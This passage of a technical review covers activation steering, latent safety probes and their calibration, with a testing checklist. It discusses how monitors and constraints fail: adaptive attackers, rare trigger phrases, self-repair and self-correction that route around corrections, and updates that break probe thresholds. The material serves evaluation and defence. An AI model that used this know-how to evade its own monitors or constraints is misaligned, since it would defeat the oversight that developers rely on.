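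The probe can use a low threshold because an alarm leads to a second check instead of a refusal. In a month-long trial on production traffic, the probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the full system flagged 0.05% for refusal. The full system used about a fortieth of the computation needed to run a single large classifier on everything. Cunningham and colleagues contrast the 0.05% with 0.38% for an earlier system, but their comparison also includes two intermediate systems with refusal rates below 0.04%. The final design therefore saved computation but did not have the lowest refusal rate.

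Over an estimated 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts, testers found one serious vulnerability, defined as an attack that obtained detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. The resulting rate of 0.005 per thousand attempts was the lowest of any system in the paper. However, if the attempts were independent, the 95% upper bound would be 0.024 per thousand, higher than the measured rate for even the oldest system (0.019). In fact, the attempts were not independent, because testers learn from their failures, so the hours of skilled effort are more informative than the rate.

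All these systems depend on the quality of their signal. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) compared several statistical methods and found that calibrating one threshold was simple and effective, but any weakness in the score also weakens the monitor.

### Conformal bounds on steering

The strength of a correction is harder to calibrate than the threshold of a stop rule, because a stronger correction is not always safer. In *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026), steering made models' stated confidence more accurate up to a moderate strength, after which the benefit usually levelled off or shrank. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that when the loss is not monotone, their method's expected loss can be arbitrarily close to the loss's upper bound, $B$.

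They also restore the guarantee by replacing the loss at each strength with the worst loss at that strength or any greater one. This is of little use if the strongest setting turns the text into nonsense, because every weaker setting then receives the same bad loss. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) keeps the original losses and adds an error term of order $\sqrt{\log m / n}$ for $m$ candidate settings and $n$ calibration cases. With 100 settings and 1,000 cases, this term is about 0.07 before constants, far more than a 1% target allows. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) shows that monotonicity matters because it keeps the choice of threshold stable when one case changes, and that other stable procedures can also control the risk.

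Another solution is to calibrate when to intervene. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (2026) estimates how safe an answer is at each step and intervenes if the estimate falls below a threshold. It calibrates the threshold using the lowest estimate in each of a set of safe answers, so that it interferes with at most a share $\alpha$ of safe answers on average. This holds even if the estimates are poor, though the method may then rarely intervene. The calibration does not bound how many harmful answers remain. *Learning What to Say to Your VLA* (2026) steers robots by changing their instructions, and limits how often it does so when the new instructions would make the robot perform worse.

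Both methods act on words rather than hidden states. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) likewise calibrates a parameter that controls which actions a system takes. Developers could apply the same mathematics to a method like LiSeCo by scoring the text it produces after correction. They would have to generate new text for every candidate setting, because each correction changes the answer. With a stop rule, they can evaluate every threshold from one set of recorded scores.

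### Failures too rare to sample

At a failure rate of one in ten million, 3,000 trials will almost certainly produce no failures, but a service that produces ten million responses a day will average one failure a day. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) calls the task of measuring such rates low-probability estimation. The task requires a precisely defined input distribution and a failure that a program can detect. In the paper's experiments, the failure was the model choosing a particular token.

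One approach is to fit a distribution to sampled values of a quantity inside the model and extrapolate to its tail. Suppose a forbidden token's score minus the highest score among the other tokens has a mean of −10 and a standard deviation of 2. The model picks the forbidden token if this margin rises above 0, which is five standard deviations above the mean. If the margin is normally distributed, this happens with probability about $3 \times 10^{-7}$, and a thousand samples are enough to estimate that probability roughly. But if one prompt in 100,000 contains a hidden trigger that always produces the token, the true rate is over thirty times higher, and a sample of a thousand prompts has a 99% chance of not including the trigger.

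Importance sampling deliberately draws more of the inputs that are likely to cause failures, then corrects for having done so. Suppose that a certain word causes every failure and appears in one prompt in a million. Testers could include the word in half of their prompts and give each failure a weight of $10^{-6}/0.5$. If 1,500 of 3,000 prompts then fail, the estimated rate is

$$\frac{1{,}500 \times 2\times 10^{-6}}{3{,}000} = 10^{-6}$$

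This works only if the testers, or an automated search, know to try that word.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) targets failure probabilities between $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-9}$ by dividing the path to failure into levels. For example, if 1% of prompts reach the first level, and 1% of the prompts at each level reach the next, the chance of reaching the fourth is $10^{-8}$. Estimating the probability of each step takes thousands of prompts, instead of the hundreds of millions needed to estimate the whole path directly. The paper also proposes a way to score the estimates that accounts for the different consequences of guessing too high and too low.

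All three approaches produce estimates, not upper bounds. The estimates can be far too low if a failure has a cause that never appears in the samples.

### Inputs an attacker chooses

A sampling bound doesn't hold against an attacker, who can choose to send only prompts on which the model fails. Even if the 3,000 clean trials correctly put the failure rate below 0.1%, someone who knows a rare trigger phrase could succeed every time. Similarly, BarrierSteer stopped nearly all static attacks on Gemma 2 but only about half of the adaptive ones.

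A weaker bound holds when the distribution of inputs changes slightly. Suppose the calibration cases are independent draws from one distribution and new inputs come from another. The expected loss on the new inputs is at most $\alpha + B\,d$, where $d$ is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any event. With $\alpha = 0.01$, $B = 1$ and $d = 0.05$, the limit rises from 1% to 6%. An attacker who sends only inputs that almost never occur in ordinary use can make $d$ close to 1, and the bound then rules out no possible value of the expected loss.

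*Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) tests thresholds calibrated on clean data in a system that pools four language models' answers to multiple-choice questions. The system acts if only one answer remains plausible and otherwise refers the question to a human. Exposing the models to a unanimous wrong answer could leave that answer as the only plausible one, in which case the system acted on it without human review. In one test, the set of plausible answers contained the correct one only 63.0% of the time.

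A conformal guarantee can cover an attacker whose options are fixed in advance. Angelopoulos and colleagues replace each calibration loss with the worst loss over a set of permitted changes, such as all changes to an input up to a certain size. The bound then holds when an attacker makes any of those changes to a randomly drawn input. The worst loss is difficult to compute, though. An adversarial search may miss it, which would leave the threshold too lenient, and verifiers can't yet handle large models.

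## Testing whether the constraint holds in use

A constrained model may come with a theorem about its hidden states or a failure rate measured on test prompts, but neither covers everything that can go wrong in use. The table gives a sequence of tests for such a model.

| Test | What to measure | What failure looks like | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcement | The signal after every correction, in the code that will run | Any state outside the allowed region | A stricter limit, or a final check that stops the run |
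| Other routes | The concept at later layers and other tokens, and the behaviour itself | The concept or the behaviour comes back | Constrain more layers and every token |
| Unfamiliar states | Answers in which the constraint acted, counted separately | Harmful or incoherent text in those answers | Smaller corrections, or stopping the answer |
| Strength | Violations and usefulness at each setting | No setting is acceptable on both | Another signal or layer |
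| Adversaries | Success of attackers who know the defence | Much more success than fixed attacks have | An independent check on the output, and limits on attempts |
| Model changes | Ranking, threshold and behaviour after each update | More false alarms or more misses | Realign or retrain the probe, then reset the threshold |
| Several constraints | Each behaviour under one constraint and under all of them | One constraint undoes another | Stated priorities, and a rule for stopping |
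| Long tasks | Failures per complete task | An acceptable rate per step but not per task | Checks on actions outside the model |

Enforcement is the easiest to test, because a program can log the score after each correction. The theorems assume exact arithmetic, but many models use bfloat16, a number format whose only values between 8 and 16 are multiples of 1/16. A corrected coordinate of 10.03 rounds to 10, which may put the state back outside the region.

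### Routes around the correction

A model with 32 layers computes 32,000 hidden states for a prompt of 1,000 tokens. A constraint on the last token at one layer changes only one of them. Later layers can rebuild what the constraint removed, and attention can copy it from the other 999 tokens.

Researchers have measured this kind of compensation, called self-repair, by disabling parts of a model. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tested a 7-billion-parameter model on 1,209 factual prompts. They replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on other prompts, which lowered the score of the model's preferred next token. When they replaced the output of a middle layer, changes in later layers offset about 70% of the drop. Some later attention layers contributed more than usual, and late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the preferred token's score,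 lowered it less.

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) disabled individual attention heads in several model families as the models processed ordinary text. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's score, but disabling it lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the model has compensated for the other 0.3. The amount of this self-repair varied greatly between tokens and sometimes exceeded the head's direct contribution.

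Normalisation alone has been credited with perhaps 30% of the repair. Suppose that normalisation rescales each state to length 1, so that $(3, 4)$ becomes $(0.6, 0.8)$. If a correction removes the first coordinate before normalisation, the state $(0, 4)$ becomes $(0, 1)$, and the second coordinate is 1 instead of 0.8. A correction that shortens the state can therefore amplify the remaining components.

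Those experiments disabled components. Steering experiments are closer to a constraint because both edit the hidden state. In *Stories in Space* (2026), steering at one layer changed the probe's reading there, but the change disappeared within a few layers and the output stayed the same. Steering a range of layers had an effect that lasted to the output. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) added a vector at one layer and subtracted it at a later one. In all 14 cases, the subtraction removed the steering effect unless the subtraction came late in the network, at about layer 18 or beyond. These results suggest that a correction works only while its trace remains in the residual stream.

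The usual remedy is to correct several successive layers. *CircuitSteer* (2026) does this specifically to stop later layers from compensating, and the approach also worked better for LiSeCo and activation capping. Testers can look for remaining routes by applying probes at later layers and comparing corrected runs with uncorrected ones. They can then extend the constraint to every token of the prompt. If the behaviour stops only then, attention was probably carrying the information from tokens that the original constraint missed.

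A model can also get around a constraint through the text it writes. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered models towards irrelevant topics while the models answered questions. In 3.8% of its answers, Llama 3.3 70B wrote something like "wait, that's not right", started again and gave a better answer, although the steering was still active. The rate was below 1% in four smaller models. Telling the 70B model to stop if it noticed itself going off-topic raised its rate to 14.8%.

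Much of this recovery is a response to the text already written. An unsteered model given an off-topic opening also restarted its answer, in 7–13.5% of cases. McKenzie and colleagues warn that the same recovery could undo beneficial steering, though they did not test a safety constraint. They counted only explicit restarts, so they would have missed answers that returned to the topic without one.

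### States that no prompt produces

A correction can also put the model in a hidden state that no prompt can produce. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that this almost surely happens when the correction adds a steering vector.

The proof relies on how few states in a continuous space prompts can reach. A prompt is a finite sequence of tokens from a finite vocabulary, so the set of all prompts is countable, and each prompt gives one state at a chosen layer and token. A random shift from one of these states would almost never land on another, just as adding a random real number to a whole number almost never gives another whole number.

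Mishra and colleagues take two prompts and consider the squared distance between the steered state of one and the natural state of the other, as a function of the model's weights and the steering vector. For smooth activation functions, this function is real-analytic, meaning it equals its Taylor series near every point. A real-analytic function that is not zero everywhere is zero only on a set of measure zero, so with random weights and a random vector, the two states match with probability zero. Because there are only countably many pairs of prompts, the probability that at least one pair matches is also zero.

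The result also holds for trained models and for difference-of-means vectors, which depend on the model's weights. Even if someone chooses a vector that makes the states match at one token, the states almost surely differ at the next.

The theorem does not cover corrections that depend on the state, such as LiSeCo's, but a counting argument gives the same conclusion. All possible prompts give only countably many probe scores, so a typical limit equals none of them. A corrected state scores exactly at the limit, so no prompt produces it.

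Even a shift of one billionth would prevent an exact match, so the distance between states matters more than the mismatch itself. In three models with between 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, Mishra and colleagues searched the whole vocabulary for the token whose natural state was closest to each steered state. Even the closest was far away, whereas the same search recovered the prompt exactly from unsteered states. The closest tokens usually reproduced the original prompt, so steering had moved the state away from the one its prompt naturally produces without bringing it near another prompt's state. Mishra and colleagues did not establish how close a longer or differently worded prompt could come.

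Tests of the original model on ordinary prompts give little reason to expect good behaviour after a correction, because they never run the model's later layers on corrected states. Testing the constrained model helps only if the constraint acts during the test. If the constraint corrects the model's state on one in 1,000 ordinary prompts, a test of 3,000 such prompts will contain about three corrected runs. Even if none of the three fails, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate of corrected runs is 63%. Testers therefore need many prompts that trigger the constraint, including harmless ones that trigger it by mistake.

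Smaller edits may keep the internal state closer to those the model normally produces. In *GAPS*, Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues (2026) change a coordinate only if it carries information about the concept and its current value is more like the unwanted examples than the wanted ones. They added this rule to Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering, which otherwise changes every coordinate. For the same permitted loss of capability, 0.48% of Gemma 3 4B's continuations were toxic with the rule and 3.52% without it, compared with 6.52% without any steering.

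### Predicting whether steering will work

The right strength for a correction varies between concepts and prompts. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 150 concepts, 50 prompts and many strengths on three models, producing 1.4 million steered answers. A language model classified each answer as understeered (the concept was missing), successful (it expressed the concept and still answered the prompt) or oversteered (it no longer answered the prompt coherently).

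Average success rates ranged from 11% to 23%, depending on the model and method. These averages include steering strengths that were much too low or too high, so a well-chosen strength would do better. Surface features such as emojis were harder to produce than broader ones such as a persona. For some concepts, steering went from too weak to too strong within a narrow range of strengths.

Fan and colleagues then trained a classifier to predict the outcome from the first six tokens. The classifier compares the hidden states with and without steering on the same tokens, at several layers. The direction of the change was more informative than its size, and the first two tokens accounted for more than three quarters of the predictive weight. On concepts it had not been trained on, the classifier reached a macro-F1 of about 0.7. Macro-F1 averages a measure of accuracy over the three outcomes,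 and always guessing the same outcome would score below 0.34.

Developers can use these predictions to find a good steering strength. Trying only the 20 most promising strengths for each prompt achieved about 98% of the success of trying them all, while generating about 11% as many tokens. A system could also stop an answer early if the classifier predicted that steering would fail, though Fan and colleagues did not test this. The classifier missed between 23% and 32% of understeered answers, so it would not be enough as the only safeguard.

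Developers should measure safety and usefulness at the same steering strength. Combining scores taken at different strengths may suggest a trade-off that no single strength achieves. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that, for every method tested in AxBench, models followed instructions steadily less well as steering strength increased. At early layers, even the presence of the target concept rose at first and then fell.

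### What a fair adaptive evaluation reports

Inputs optimised against a latent monitor can defeat it, even if the monitor stops every attack in a fixed test set. An evaluation that takes this seriously has to report more than one success rate:

- What the attackers knew and controlled. Some can only type prompts, while others can see the probe's scores or change the hidden states. Mishra and colleagues recommend reporting prompt access and internal access separately, because an edit to the hidden states may have no equivalent prompt.
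- How many attempts and how much skilled work each goal received. Even an attack that rarely works can succeed if the attacker can keep trying.
- Whether the attackers worked against the final version of the defence. If the developers changed it afterwards, the result describes an older system.
- Results for each attack and model, with the variation between repeated runs. An average over nine attacks can hide one that always works.
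- How the graders recognised success. They should not rely on the classifier that labelled the probe's training data, and they should count incoherent answers separately from refusals.
- Refusals of safe requests and general ability at the same settings. BarrierSteer stopped most adaptive attacks on Qwen2 only at settings where it also refused most safe prompts.
- The same attacks on the undefended model and on a cheap alternative, such as a safety reminder in the prompt.

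### After the model changes

Developers often update a model without updating its probe. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B, then applied them unchanged to updated versions. Fine-tuning lowered the AUROC by at least 0.05 in 43–54% of cases, depending on the method. Quantisation, which stores the weights with fewer bits, did so in only 0.8–3.3%. Probes for private information degraded most, with large drops in 57% of all cases, compared with 8% for probes related to refusal. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) also reports that refusal training damaged probes much more than quantisation alone did.

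A model update can make a probe's old threshold unusable even when its AUROC barely changes. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set thresholds that flagged 1% of harmless prompts and then updated the models. The share of harmless prompts flagged at least doubled in 10 of 18 cases, reaching 15.12% in the worst, and fell by at least half in one other. No probe's AUROC changed by more than 0.0058.

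This can happen because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose harmless prompts have normally distributed scores with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so a threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of them. If an update raises every score by 1.3, harmful prompts still rank above harmless ones as often as before, but the old threshold now flags about 15% of harmless prompts.

Both problems have remedies that need no new labels. Duan runs the same unlabelled texts through the old and new models and fits a map between their hidden states. In all 111 cases that needed repair, this recovered at least half the lost AUROC or brought it back above 0.70. But Shire and Kim found that one kind of map left the false-alarm rate wrong by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 cases, and another did so in 13. Developers therefore also have to reset the threshold by running stored harmless prompts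 through the new model. In the nine cases of the study's first phase, resetting brought the average rate to within 4% of its target. Developers still need labelled harmful prompts to check whether the probe catches harmful requests.

A quantised model still needs checking, because the threshold may shift even if AUROC stays the same, and a proof about the original weights does not cover the rounded ones. *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (2026) found that SAE features can deteriorate while the model predicts text about as well as before, though the study did not test whether this affects steering.

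A constraint may stop working even when the weight edit that imposes it remains almost intact. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) built steering into the weights of five models and then fine-tuned them on ordinary data. One edit suppressed refusals, lowering the average refusal rate on harmful prompts from 90% to 6%. Supervised fine-tuning raised it to 61%, although only about 0.1% of the training examples were refusals and fine-tuning reversed only 0.4% of the weight edit on average. After reinforcement learning on different data, the refusal rate was 7%.

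An engineer who checked only the edit would have concluded that nothing had changed. The models could already refuse before the edit, which may have made recovery easier, so a newly taught behaviour might not return as readily. But harmful behaviour that a constraint suppresses is also something the model could already do, which is another reason to repeat the behavioural tests after every fine-tuning run.

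### When constraints conflict

Two constraints that each work alone can fail when combined. For example, if one requires $h_1 \le 0$ and another requires $h_1 \ge 1$, no state satisfies both. Two linear constraints can rule out every state only if their directions are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite directions can also cause problems.

Suppose the hidden state is at the origin, and two limits each require a move of length 1 along their own direction. If the angle between the directions is $\varphi$, the shortest move that satisfies both has length

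$$\frac{1}{\cos(\varphi/2)}$$

If two limits each need a correction of length 1 on their own, the smallest joint correction that meets both has length 1.4 when their directions are 90 degrees apart and 11.5 when they are 170 degrees apart. The solver reports success in both cases, but the longer correction moves the state much further from the states the model normally computes. Testers should therefore record the size of the joint correction as well as whether the limits hold.

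Constraints can require conflicting behaviours even when their limits are compatible. The pharmacy might forbid its assistant to discuss excessive doses and also require it to help in emergencies. If a customer has just swallowed too many tablets, the answer has to follow both rules. Designers have to decide in advance which rule takes priority and what the system does when it can't satisfy both. It could, for example, show an emergency number that the model did not write. With 14 constraints there are 91 pairs, so tests should at least cover the pairs that often act on the same prompts.

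### Long tasks and larger models

An agent that searches the web, runs programs and sends messages may take hundreds of steps on one task, so small rates of failure and false alarms per step add up. Failures in real tasks are rarely independent, because text from an early mistake or a misleading web page stays in the context and influences later steps. The usual way of calculating the total failure rate from the rate per step doesn't account for this dependence.

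Testing complete tasks does not require assuming that the steps within a task fail independently. If developers test individual steps instead, keeping failures below 1% of 1,000-step tasks requires a failure rate of about one in 100,000 per step. Showing that rate with 95% confidence takes about 300,000 steps without a failure. About 300 independent tasks without a failure support the same claim directly, if they resemble the tasks in use. Actions with lasting effects also need checks outside the model, like the pharmacy software that rejects oversized orders.

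Most published evidence comes from small models. The main tests of LiSeCo, SaP and BarrierSteer used models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. Fereidouni and colleagues used models with at most 4 billion, Fan and colleagues about 3 billion, and Glass and colleagues 14 billion. Tests of activation capping used models with up to 70 billion. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the sizes of their leading models, but some open models had about a trillion parameters in 2025, more than 100 times the size of the largest model in the BarrierSteer tests.

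Google DeepMind and Anthropic have tried probes on much more capable systems, but only to trigger refusals or further checks, so these trials provide little evidence about correcting hidden states at that scale. McKenzie and colleagues saw frequent recovery from steering only in their largest model. They could not tell whether its size, architecture or training was responsible, but a larger model may still resist a method that worked at 8 billion parameters, even if the original tests showed no resistance.

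### Questions to ask about a "guaranteed" constraint

1. Does the guarantee cover hidden states, the text, or what happens after someone acts on the text?
2. Which inputs and which exact version of the weights does it cover, and does the system check for them?
3. What evidence shows that the signal still measures the concept after a correction?
4. Which layers and tokens does the constraint leave alone?
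5. In how many test runs did the constraint act, and how many of those ended badly?
6. What does the system do when it can't reach the allowed region?
7. Who attacked the final version, with what access and how many attempts, and how many safe requests did it refuse at the same settings?
8. What observation would prove the guarantee false?
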